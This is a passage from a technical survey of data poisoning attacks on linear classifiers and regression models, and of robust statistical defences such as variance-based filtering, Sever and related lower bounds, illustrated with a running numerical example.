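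Two distinct points are enough to attack a support vector machine, at least when the permitted region stays fixed, so clustering the corrupted points need not reduce the damage they do.

### When regularisation makes things worse

Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks on Enron more damaging when the sphere rule was in place, because it made it harder for the classifier to fit the clean and corrupted points together. Koh and colleagues prepared the attacks for one regularisation strength, then varied the strength the defender used from a tenth of that value to ten times it. The sphere rule doesn't depend on the classifier, so the defender trained on the same corrupted points at every strength.

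Weak regularisation wasn't a dependable defence, however. At the lowest strength, one attack produced less than 10% error, but another still produced 22%. Stronger regularisation also changes which points the classifier fits badly, which can expose some of the corrupted ones to the loss rule.

A 2019 study by Ambra Demontis and colleagues found instead that attacks did more damage when regularisation was weaker. Koh and colleagues point out that the defenders in that study used no sanitization and had few training points relative to the number of dimensions. A classifier can easily overfit under those conditions, so regularisation helps more.

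### Why some datasets are so much easier to attack

Steinhardt and colleagues attributed IMDB's vulnerability to its many dimensions and irrelevant features. Each irrelevant feature adds random variation without moving the classes farther apart. Because of this variation, the sphere rule has to allow points farther from the mean. Suppose we add 30,000 coordinates of pure noise to the running example. Clean points now lie about 200 from their class mean instead of 100, while the class means are still 4 apart. Corrupted points that make up 3% of a class can now move its mean by 6 instead of 3.

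Koh and colleagues suggested that high dimension and poor linear separation make Enron and IMDB easy to attack, but left the question open. Suya and colleagues tested a more precise version of the idea. They took the weight vector of the classifier trained on clean data and projected everything onto it. Then they compared the distance between the class means with two other quantities: the standard deviation within the classes, and the width of the region where the attacker may place points. Higher ratios should mean a safer dataset. The table gives their results for support vector machines with 3% corrupted data and no sanitization:

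| Dataset | Error on clean data | Increase after attack (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
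| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The number of dimensions can't fully explain the differences, because all three pairs of digits have 784 pixels, yet the attack did more than twice as much damage to 4 and 9 as to the other two pairs. Low error on clean data doesn't mean a dataset is safe either. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as vulnerable. Adult had the highest clean error and one of the smallest increases in error, although its ratios predict that small increase only if we leave out the test points that the clean classifier already gets wrong.

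Both ratios seem to matter. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the sphere and slab rules, the ratio of separation to permitted width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the 0.14 for the digits 4 and 9. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the rules. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, so narrowing the permitted region helped only a little.

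A ratio of 1.18 is odd for a dataset with an error of only 2.9%, because two Gaussian classes with that ratio would overlap enough to give an error of about 28%. I suspect a few emails have extreme scores and inflate the spread. Either way, Enron doesn't look much like the Gaussian classes of the running example, whose ratios are 4 and about 0.02.

In another experiment, Suya and colleagues kept the task the same, separating trucks from ships, but trained linear classifiers on the outputs of different neural networks. Better networks gave higher ratios and smaller increases in error, with a correlation of −0.98 between the increase and each ratio. They describe these results only as correlations, although their early tests on MNIST-1-7, which changed one factor at a time, showed the same pattern. Their main comparison doesn't include IMDB, so it doesn't test the irrelevant-feature explanation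 on the dataset that prompted it.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

Steinhardt and colleagues gave the attackers in their experiments the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, and Koh and colleagues also gave theirs the test set. An attack that succeeds with this much knowledge might be impossible in practice.

Koh and colleagues tested their three attacks on Enron without parts of this knowledge. Without the test set, the attacks produced errors of 11%, 17% and 19%, compared with 18%, 23% and 24% with it. The attack that directly maximised the error on the test set weakened the most. The other two used the test set mainly to choose a bad classifier to aim for.

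They then let the defender train differently from what the attacker expected, using either a single quick pass through the data or the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the rules, but the loss rule now prevented much of the damage. This makes sense because the attacker has to predict which points the defender's classifier will fit well, and that prediction is less reliable when the attacker is wrong about the classifier.

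They didn't test an attacker who lacks the clean training data. They expected such an attacker to do nearly as well with a similar dataset if the training set was large, since the attacks depend on the training data mainly through an average over many points.

The ability to choose labels may be a bigger assumption. The corrupted points look normal to automatic rules, but a person reading the emails might notice that some labels are wrong. Attackers who could only copy existing points and flip their labels did much less damage. The experiments are therefore most relevant to systems that accept both content and labels from users without anyone checking them.

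### Work from 2025 and 2026

A more recent experiment helps separate the effect of coordination from that of bad data in general. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly mislabeled training images of all ten MNIST digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, a linear support vector machine lost 5 percentage points of accuracy. In earlier work by Koh and colleagues, adding 3% coordinated points raised the error on the same ten digits from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere rule and to 13.7% against the loss rule. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers differed in training and in clean accuracy, but the coordinated attack did at least as much damage with far fewer points.

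Clustering can also reveal an attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, reversed the nearest-neighbour rule and flagged points that were unusually close to their neighbours. They tested this on a known attack that makes each corrupted image by combining several genuine ones. The combined images lie close together near a class mean, where clean points are rare in high-dimensional data. With 20% corrupted data, the reversed rule flagged every corrupted image and no clean ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

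Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance threshold that gave the best accuracy, which a defender can't do without knowing which points are corrupted. They also left the study of attacks designed to evade the rule to future work. In the running example, a clean point is about 137 from its nearest neighbour. The reversed rule would catch the group with a shared shift of 67, because its members are only about 105 apart. It would miss the group with a shift of 10, whose members are as far apart as clean points. An attacker could therefore evade the rule by spreading the points out, but this would reduce their effect on the mean.

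In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied this trade-off in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, they designed attacks with an adjustable balance between damage and the risk of detection. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers tested the attacks on four real datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, against three existing defences: Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors; TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model and keeps the points with the smallest errors; and SEVER, which looks for outlying gradients.

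The stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but when the attacker put most weight on avoiding detection, most defences left the model with a larger error than it would have had with no defence. This can happen with TRIM when enough corrupted points lie close to the clean data. The fitted line moves towards the corrupted points, some clean points then have larger errors than the corrupted ones, and TRIM discards those clean points.

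These attacks often used much more corrupted data than the 3% in the earlier classification experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is realistic when the data come from sensors, since many devices from one supplier may share the same weakness. They also propose a defence called BayesClean, which rejects points too far outside the model's range of uncertainty, without requiring the defender to guess how many to remove. That range widens when the corrupted points don't match the clean data. BayesClean did better than most alternatives once corrupted points made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data. But the attacker in these experiments never knew which defence was in place, so it is unclear how well BayesClean would work against an attack designed to evade it.

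## Can a corrupted group be found when its members cannot?

A defender can find a corrupted group without recognising any of its members, because points that together move the mean far in one direction also raise the variance in that direction. In the running example, the group with a shared shift of 10 looked ordinary under every outlier definition that scored points one at a time. But the group raises the variance along v from 1 to about 3.9, and a standard computation that does not require v in advance can find the direction of largest variance. The efficient algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues and Lai and colleagues published in 2016 both rely on this.

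### Harm and visibility grow together

Suppose corrupted points make up a share ε of the data and move the mean by δ along some direction. We can work out how much variance they must add:

1. Only a share ε of the points causes the movement, so on average these points must lie δ/ε out along that direction.
2. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so their squared deviations average at least (δ/ε)².
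3. Since they make up a share ε of the data, they add about ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance, or more.

Moving the mean by 3 with 3% of the data therefore adds about 9/0.03 = 300. The exact figure is slightly lower, because we measure variance from the mean of the whole dataset, which has moved too. If the corrupted points lie a distance a out along v, they add ε(1 − ε)a², or 0.0291a². The table shows the result for the running example, with v perpendicular to μ:

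| Displacement a | Movement of the mean | Variance along v | Error of the nearest-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.3% |
| 67 | 2.0 | 132 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 292 | 12% |

The defender can detect damaging groups extremely easily and will struggle only with groups that do almost no damage to the classifier. A displacement of 3 is close to the limit of what the defender can detect. In a clean sample of this size, chance alone makes the largest variance over all directions about 1.21, and a calculation suggests that this group would raise it to about 1.31. Below a displacement of about 1.9, the group would leave the largest variance practically unchanged, but it would also move the mean by less than 0.06, which is smaller than the error of about 0.1 already present in the mean of a million clean points.

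The variance along a direction u is uᵀΣu, and the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ maximises it, so we don't have to try directions one by one, which would be hopeless in 10,000 dimensions. We can find this eigenvector by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by Σ, rescaling it to length 1 each time. With a = 10, each multiplication by Σ stretches the component along v by a factor of 3.9 and the other components by at most about 1.2, so after ten multiplications the vector points almost exactly along v. *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, a shorter account of the 2016 work by Diakonikolas and colleagues, notes that a rough approximation to the top eigenvector is enough, which keeps the running time of each round nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

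### Stability

The argument so far assumes that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction. But the adversary may have deleted some of them, and a defence may delete more, so we need clean data whose mean and variance barely change when a few points are removed.

*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* calls this property stability. A set of clean points is (ε, δ₀)-stable around μ if the following holds whenever we keep at least a share 1 − ε of the points and choose any direction u of length 1:

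- The average of u·(x − μ) over the points we keep is between −δ₀ and δ₀.
- The average of (u·(x − μ))² over those points is within δ₀²/ε of 1.

The first condition is resilience, and the second extends it to the variance. If the clean covariance is known but isn't the identity, we can rescale the data first.

For Gaussian data with many samples, δ₀ is about 0.07 when ε is 3%, the same as for resilience. Deleting the most extreme 3% of points, half from each tail, lowers the variance from 1 to about 0.83, which is also within the limit. In general, δ₀ is of order ε√(ln(1/ε)) for Gaussian data, and reaching it takes about d/ε² samples, as for the Tukey median, up to logarithmic factors.

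If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ₀ is of order √ε. A few extreme values may then keep a clean sample from being stable, but this does little harm because we can treat those values as corrupted and apply the argument to the rest. The sample size needed is only about d/ε, or 330,000, again up to logarithmic factors.

### A certificate for the mean

Stability lets us check whether the ordinary mean is trustworthy. If the clean data are stable and no direction has variance above 1 + λ, the mean of the whole dataset is off by at most a constant times

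δ₀ + √(ελ).

To prove this, let c be the mean of the clean points still in the dataset, k the mean of the corrupted points, and g the distance between c and k.

1. Along the line from c to k, the variance of the whole dataset is (1 − ε)·(clean variance) + ε·(corrupted variance) + ε(1 − ε)·g². The last term is there because the two groups have different means.
2. This total is at most 1 + λ. The corrupted variance can't be negative, and stability keeps the clean variance from falling much below 1 − δ₀²/ε. What remains for ε(1 − ε)·g² is at most λ plus a constant times δ₀²/ε.
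3. Dividing by ε and taking the square root, we find that g is at most a constant times √(λ/ε) + δ₀/ε.
4. The overall mean lies a distance εg from c, which is at most a constant times √(ελ) + δ₀. Stability also puts c within δ₀ of the true mean μ, and adding the two distances gives the result.

The constants are small in simple cases. If the adversary in the running example could only add points and we had plenty of data, a largest variance of 1.1 would guarantee that the corrupted points had moved the mean by at most 0.063.

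The certificate doesn't identify the corrupted points or show whether there are any. If all 30,000 corrupted points lay in random directions, the dataset would still pass, correctly, because such points barely move the mean. Failing the test doesn't prove that the mean is wrong either. Lai and colleagues point out that two points far out on opposite sides of the mean can raise the variance without limit while their effects on the mean cancel.

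### The filter

When the largest variance is too high, its direction shows where to look for corrupted points. The filter uses that direction as follows:

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the current data.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and the variance along it. If this variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return m.
3. Project every point onto v and measure how far it lies from m in that direction, |v·(x − m)|.
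4. Choose a threshold T beyond which there are far more points than clean data could account for.
5. Remove the points beyond T and go back to step 1.

With a = 10, the filter finds v in the first round. The mean has moved by 0.3 along v, so the corrupted points lie about 9.7 from it in that direction, while the clean points cluster around −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 5 removes all 30,000 corrupted points and one or two clean ones. The largest variance then drops back to its normal level, and the filter stops.

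The textbook chapter's method searches for a threshold with more than four times as large a share of the data beyond it as the chapter's limit for clean data allows. Fewer than a third of the points beyond such a threshold are clean. A threshold like this must exist whenever the variance is high enough. Stable clean points can account for only part of the excess variance, so the corrupted points must account for the rest. Because they are a small share of the data, they can do this only by lying far out, where a Gaussian has very few points.

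When the two groups overlap, a filter cannot avoid deleting some clean points. Suppose the corrupted points are displaced by only 3 and otherwise have ordinary noise and, for simplicity, that the filter finds v exactly. A threshold of 3 then removes about 13,900 corrupted points and 2,700 clean ones. The remaining data are cleaner, although nobody could say which of the removed points were corrupted.

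We can measure progress over several rounds by adding the number of corrupted points still present to the number of clean points already removed. This total starts at 30,000 and falls in every round that removes more corrupted points than clean ones. If at least two thirds of the points removed in each round are corrupted, the filter can delete at most 15,000 of the 970,000 clean points, however many rounds it takes. Because the clean points are stable, losing so few of them hardly changes their mean or variance.

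In the example with a displacement of 3, about 16,000 corrupted points survive the first round. The variance along v has fallen from 1.26 to about 1.05, which is unremarkable in a sample of this size, so the filter may well stop there. This is acceptable because the error in the mean along v has fallen from 0.09 to 0.04, since fewer corrupted points remain and they lie closer to the centre than the removed ones.

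When the clean data have heavier tails, a fixed threshold can remove too many clean points, so the filter can choose the threshold at random instead. It squares each point's projected distance to get a score, draws a number uniformly between zero and the highest score, and removes every point that scores at least that number. A point's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score. When the variance is far too high, the corrupted points account for more than half of the total score, so on average the filter removes more corrupted points than clean ones. Every round removes at least one point, so the procedure always ends.

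### When the top direction is misleading

The direction of largest variance need not be the direction in which the mean has moved. Lai and colleagues describe an adversary who uses a tenth of the corrupted points as a decoy. In the running example, the adversary could place 3,000 points 100 units out along one axis, half on each side, raising the variance along that axis to about 31. The adversary could then shift the other 27,000 points together by 30 units in a perpendicular direction, where the variance would be about 25. The top eigenvector would point along the decoy axis, although only the 27,000 points have moved the mean.

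The filter handles this by running repeatedly, removing the decoy points in one round and finding the larger group in the next. Lai and colleagues instead kept many directions at once. They limited how far out any point may lie, then split the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least.

In the low-variance half, the ordinary mean is accurate. Corrupted points about 100 units out can add at most 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 to the variances of all directions combined. They can't add more than 0.06 to every one of the 5,000 directions in the high-variance half, because that would total more than 300. The excess in any direction of the low-variance half is therefore at most 0.06. By the δ²/ε rule, the mean there has moved by at most about √(0.03 × 0.06) ≈ 0.04. The algorithm keeps the mean for that half and repeats the procedure on the other half until one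 direction remains, where it takes the median.

Going from 10,000 dimensions to one takes about 13 halvings. The errors lie in perpendicular directions, so they combine to about 0.04 × √13 ≈ 0.15 instead of adding up to 0.5. This is why the method's error grows with √(log d), while the geometric median's error grows with √d. The filter avoids even this slow growth for Gaussian data.

### Tests on synthetic data and a genetic map

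The 2016 algorithms needed improvement before they worked well on real data. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) report that a naive version of the filter often removed no outliers in realistic settings, because its theoretical thresholds were too cautious. They measured projections from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of corrupted points. The adjustment assumes that the defender has a good estimate of that share.

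In their main test of mean estimation, the researchers corrupted 10% of the data and used 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 samples per dimension. They compared the filter with the ordinary mean, the geometric median, a rule that discards distant points, the algorithm of Lai and colleagues, and RANSAC, which repeatedly fits random subsets of the data. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues was somewhat worse, and the errors of the other methods grew with the dimension. The pattern was the same for several kinds of corrupted points, although the large samples made the task easier than it would be with scarce data.

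The same idea can help estimate a covariance matrix from corrupted data. Its entries are averages of products of coordinates, so we can treat the products as data and look for a direction in which they vary too much. This takes many more samples, about d²/ε² for Gaussian data. In tests with 5% corrupted data and up to 100 dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues.

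Diakonikolas and colleagues then tried the covariance filter on a well-known genetic dataset. In 2008 John Novembre and colleagues had plotted the genomes of 1,387 Europeans along the two directions of greatest variance, and the plot looked like a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial points, which made up 10% of the total. The plot no longer looked like a map, and discarding distant points didn't fix it, but the filter recovered most of the map. The method of Lai and colleagues produced a similar but more distorted map, and no other method in the comparison gave a meaningful picture.

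Nobody knows the true covariance of these data, so the researchers judged the result by eye. The filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and a variance test cannot distinguish between a small group that differs consistently from the majority and a small group of corrupted points. Novembre and colleagues had excluded immigrants by hand as genetic outliers before making the original map.

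### Sever: filtering gradients

A defender usually cares more about the trained classifier than about the class means. Training converges where the gradients of all the points cancel out, so corrupted points can move a classifier only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to these gradients. It trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss for each training point, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the points whose gradients lie farthest out in that direction and trains again.

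The theory requires the clean gradients to have limited variance in every direction at every setting of the weights. With enough data, the average clean gradient at the final weights is then at most of order σ√ε, where σ² is the limit on that variance. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension, and for a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, it also means the loss on clean data is close to the minimum. The researchers considered filtering at every step of training, but most rounds of filtering removed nothing, so Sever filters after training has finished.

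The spam experiment used the Enron emails and the attack method of Koh and colleagues. The researchers varied the attack's settings and reported the worst result for each defence. The error on clean data was 3%. With 1% corrupted data, Sever's error never exceeded 7.3%, while the worst errors of the other defences were between 13.4% and 20.5%. The other defences discarded points by distance from the mean, by loss, or by the length of their gradients. One of them measured how far each gradient lay from the average gradient. Sever uses the same information but also searches for a shared direction.

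With 3% of the data corrupted, two rounds of removal with Sever kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but the error reached 13.5% in the worst of the other six. Some corrupted emails had zero gradients in the early rounds because the classifier got them right by a wide margin. After Sever removed other corrupted points, the new classifier got these emails wrong, and their gradients became large enough to detect. A third round brought the error for all six attacks down to 7.4% or less. The researchers chose to add this round after seeing the failures. A real defender can't measure the error on clean data so easily and might stop too early.

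Sever also did better than the other defences on a drug-design task, though by a smaller margin. The task was to predict how strongly compounds affect a protein, using 3,084 training points with 410 features. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, returns all-zero weights if the products of features and responses sum to zero. The attack therefore added points whose products cancelled the clean total. With 10% corrupted data, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean points, which increased the influence of the corrupted ones.

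In both tasks, the researchers used the true share of corrupted points to decide how many to remove. They tuned the attacks to do as much damage as possible to Sever, but the attack methods had been designed to get past other defences. The results are therefore good evidence that checking for a shared direction in the gradients reveals attacks that filtering by distance or loss misses, but weaker evidence about an adversary who designs the corrupted points around Sever's own test. The same test can use other vectors in place of gradients, such as a neural network's learned features.

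### What newer algorithms improve

Recent work keeps the variance test and mostly tries to reduce how much the defender has to know or how much data they need. One approach, which also goes back to 2016, uses weights instead of removing points. Every point starts with the same weight, and points far out along the top eigenvector gradually lose weight. No point may have more weight than it would get in an ordinary average after discarding the permitted share of the data, so the algorithm can't put most of the weight on a few points.

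Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, prove that simple methods of this kind can adapt to the tails of the clean data. Earlier reweighting methods required knowing how heavy those tails were. Without that information, the simple methods achieve the best possible order of error if the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Each step needs only one top eigenvector. The permitted share of discarded data must stay below one third, and the methods also broke down at about that level in the researchers' simulations.

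If the clean covariance is unknown, the bound from Oliveira and colleagues has an extra term of order √ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction. In the running example, this term is about 0.17. They cite evidence that no algorithm in a broad class of efficient methods can do better with far fewer than d² samples, which is 100 million in the example. The method that Dong and colleagues published in 2019 still has the best running time, nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

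For problems in which only a few coordinates matter, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) replaces the top eigenvector with a test restricted to directions that involve few coordinates. The algorithm never has to write out the full covariance matrix, which would have 100 million entries in the running example. Its guarantee holds when up to 1/18 of the points, or about 5.6%, are corrupted.

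For linear regression, an algorithm from 2019 came close to the best possible error but needed about d²/ε² samples, or 10¹¹ for the dimension and corrupted share of the running example. A faster algorithm from 2020 needed only about d/ε samples, but its error was larger and it could tolerate a corrupted share of at most about 1/κ², where κ measures how unevenly the features vary. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) raises that limit to about 1/κ for Gaussian features. When κ is 10, the limit rises from 1% to 10%, ignoring constants. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) also uses robust mean estimation to help reconstruct a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases.

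Mean-shift contamination assumes a weaker adversary, who can only create corrupted points by moving ordinary noisy ones. The group with a displacement of 3 and ordinary noise fits this description, but 30,000 identical points on the shell don't. For Gaussian data, *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose error goes to zero as the sample grows, even if 49% of the points are corrupted and the defender doesn't know the share. No algorithm can do this under Huber's model.

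However, the amount of data needed can grow as 2^(1/error²), which is already about 10³⁰ for an error of 0.1. For Gaussian noise, this is close to the minimum for any algorithm. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies which other distributions of clean data allow the error to shrink to zero at all.

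## When does a test of the whole dataset fail too?

The variance test can fail when there are too few points, when nobody knows how much the clean data should vary, or when the adversary shifts the mean slightly while keeping the variance normal. It also fails when most of the data is corrupted, because it may then remove the clean points. Some of these failures harm the defender much more than others.

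### Too little data

Suppose the running example had only 1,000 positive points instead of 1,000,000, and 30 of them formed a corrupted group with a displacement of 10. The group would still raise the true variance along v from 1 to about 3.9. But 1,000 points are too few to measure the variance accurately in 10,000 dimensions. For n clean points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of the measured covariance matrix is about (1 + √(d/n))². This is 1.21 for a million points and about 17 for a thousand. With a thousand points, the measured variance is also exactly zero in at least 9,000 orthogonal directions, because 1,000 points span at most 1,000 dimensions.

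A standard result about random matrices is that extra variance along one direction changes the largest eigenvalue noticeably only if it exceeds about √(d/n). With a million points this threshold is 0.1, so the group's excess of 2.9 is obvious. With a thousand points the threshold is about 3.2, so noise hides the excess and the test misses the group.

Missing this group does little harm. It moves the mean by 0.3, while sampling noise alone puts the mean of 1,000 clean points off by about 3.2. A group that makes up a fraction ε of the data and moves the mean by δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance, so it stays hidden only while δ is below about √(ε·√(d/n)). This is the geometric mean of ε and the sampling error √(d/n), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible error for a Gaussian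 mean as order √(d/n) + ε. A hidden group therefore adds at most a constant multiple of the error that every method already has. Groups that do serious damage remain visible. A displacement of 67 adds about 131 to the variance, which stands out even among 1,000 points.

Finding out whether the data are clean at all is harder. Suppose the defender knows what the mean should be and wants to check whether it has moved by some fixed distance. If the data are purely Gaussian, a number of samples proportional to √d is enough. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that the number becomes proportional to d if a small share of the data may be corrupted, even if that share is only a hundredth of the distance. In the running example, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100, ignoring constants. Deciding whether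 data come from one Gaussian or an equal mixture of two also takes a number of samples proportional to d. Both bounds apply to every algorithm, regardless of how long it runs.

The defender may also want to know how accurate an estimate is. Efficient algorithms can reach the best possible error without being told ε, but *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets* shows that nobody can compute an equally small region that is guaranteed to contain the true mean. If the defender knows only that at most 5% of the data is corrupted, the width of the smallest such region is of order

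1/√(ln(n/d)) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

The first term remains even if the data are clean, because clean-looking data could also be corrupted data with a different mean. To halve that term, the defender has to raise n/d to the fourth power, which in the running example means going from a million points to a trillion.

### Unknown natural variance

A variance of 3.9 is suspicious only if we know that clean data have a variance of 1. If the defender knows only that the clean variance is between 1 and 4 in each direction, the variance caused by the group with a displacement of 10 is within the normal range, and more data doesn't help the variance test.

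If the clean variance may exceed 1 by up to λ, a corrupted share ε of the points can move the mean by about √(ελ) without raising the variance above its permitted limit. With λ = 3, the shift is 0.3 when 3% of the points are corrupted and 0.095 when 0.3% are, so cutting the corruption by a factor of ten reduces the shift only by a factor of about three. The guarantee therefore weakens from roughly order ε to order √ε.

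If the clean data could have any shape, no method can improve on an error of order √ε. A smaller error is possible for Gaussian data, because a clump of 3% of the points, 10 units out along v, doesn't fit a Gaussian of any variance. The Tukey median would have an error of order ε, but we can't compute it in 10,000 dimensions.

One remedy is to rescale the data using an estimate of the clean covariance. The corrupted points can distort that estimate too, so it has to be robust. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of two. But Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs close to d² samples, or 100 million in the running example.

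*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2025) gives an algorithm that avoids the d² barrier when the corrupted share is small. The earlier lower bound applies when that share is at least of order 1/log d. The new algorithm needs about ε²d^(2+2δ) + d^(1+δ) samples, where δ can be any positive constant. If we ignore δ and the constant factors, this is about 100,000 samples in the running example, a thousandth of d². The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't succeed with far fewer than ε²d² samples.

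Uneven variance is a bigger problem in regression. The fast algorithm in *On efficient robust regression* has an error of order √(εκ) times the noise level, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and κ is the ratio of the features' largest variance to their smallest. With 3% corruption, raising κ from 1 to 10 raises √(εκ) from 0.17 to 0.55. The paper proves that algorithms in the same broad class need roughly d² samples to do substantially better, where d is the number of features, at least when the corrupted share isn't too small.

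According to the paper, no known efficient algorithm beats guessing zero for every coefficient when εκ is large, unless it has about ε²d² samples or more. The paper also gives the first formal evidence that efficient algorithms need at least about ε²d·min(κ², d) samples to do much better than guessing zero. For κ = 100 in the running example, that is 90,000 samples.

### A hidden direction

Even with plenty of data and a known variance of 1, an adversary who can delete points as well as add them can move the mean without changing the covariance. For example, if the adversary takes a million clean positive points and deletes the 3% that are most extreme along v, half from each tail, the variance along v falls to 0.83. The adversary then adds 30,000 points displaced by 2.6 along v, with ordinary noise in every other direction. These points bring the variance along v back to 1, so the variance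 test can't detect the change, even though the mean has moved by 0.08.

An adversary who can only add points is much more constrained. Any displacement above about 1 raises the variance, so the largest shift that leaves the variance unchanged is about 0.03.

The defender could look beyond the variance. The k-th moment of the data along a line is the average of the k-th power of their positions on it, and the adversary's trick above disturbs some of the higher moments. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore constructed data that match more of them. Their data follow a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v they follow another distribution, whose first m moments equal those of a Gaussian. The defender has to find v, and the natural approaches all run into difficulties:

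- Moments up to the m-th look Gaussian in every direction, so the defender has to examine higher ones. There are d^k moments of order k, counting every combination of coordinates. In 10,000 dimensions that makes 10⁸ second moments, 10¹² third moments and 10¹⁶ fourth moments.
- A random direction u is nearly perpendicular to v, with u·v typically about 0.01. The data projected onto u are almost entirely ordinary noise, and the remaining difference from a Gaussian shrinks like |u·v|^(m+1). For m = 3 this is about 10⁻⁸.
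- The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with a power of d, and testing one of them reveals almost nothing about the others.

A theorem about these difficulties has to specify what an algorithm may do. A statistical query algorithm receives averages over the data distribution instead of individual points. It chooses a bounded function of one point, such as a function that is 1 when u·x is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and receives the function's average with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Estimating the average that precisely from real data takes about 1/τ² samples. The variance test and the filter both work with averages of this kind, as did every algorithm known in 2016 with a good guarantee for these problems.

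When an adversary can replace points in Gaussian data with known covariance, the lower bound rules out any efficient statistical query algorithm with an error well below ε√(ln(1/ε)), which is roughly what the filter achieves. Reaching an error of order ε takes either exponentially many queries or a precision of d^(−k), where k grows at least as fast as (ln(1/ε))^(1/4) as ε shrinks. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also give an algorithm that reaches order ε in time d^(O(√(ln(1/ε)))), so this error is achievable, but with a running time that rises steeply as ε shrinks.

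In the running example, ε√(ln(1/ε)) is 0.06 and ε is 0.03. I don't think a defender would notice the difference, because the sampling error is 0.1. The barrier disappears in Huber's model, where the adversary only adds points. A polynomial-time algorithm from 2017 reaches an error of order ε in that model.

Two papers from 2026 use hidden directions to show much larger gaps between what is possible and what is efficient. One of them, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets*, studies the guaranteed regions discussed earlier. It shows that a statistical query algorithm that produces a region of width 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or queries so precise that answering them takes about d^(cm) samples, for some constant c. The paper also gives an algorithm that nearly matches this bound.

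*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regression where the adversary can corrupt the responses but not the inputs. With one input variable, the defender can keep only points with large inputs. A wrong response then changes the estimated slope less, because the same vertical error is spread over a longer horizontal distance. The error in the estimated slope approaches zero as the dataset grows, even if 10% of the responses are corrupted. An earlier paper claimed to prove this impossible, but the 2026 paper shows that the proof was wrong.

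In high dimensions, nearly all inputs have about the same length, so the defender can't select them by length and has to select by projection instead. The best estimator searches every direction. The paper proves that a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries or exponentially fine precision to improve on the usual error of order ε, so although a smaller error is possible, probably nobody can achieve it in high dimensions.

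### How strong is this evidence?

A statistical query lower bound needs no unproved assumptions, but it covers only one class of algorithms, so a different kind might still succeed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where such a bound overstates how many samples are needed to recover a signal from noisy four-dimensional tables with p entries along each side. Statistical query algorithms need about p³ samples for symmetric tables, while an efficient method based on eigenvectors needs about p². With p = 100, that is about a million samples versus 10,000.

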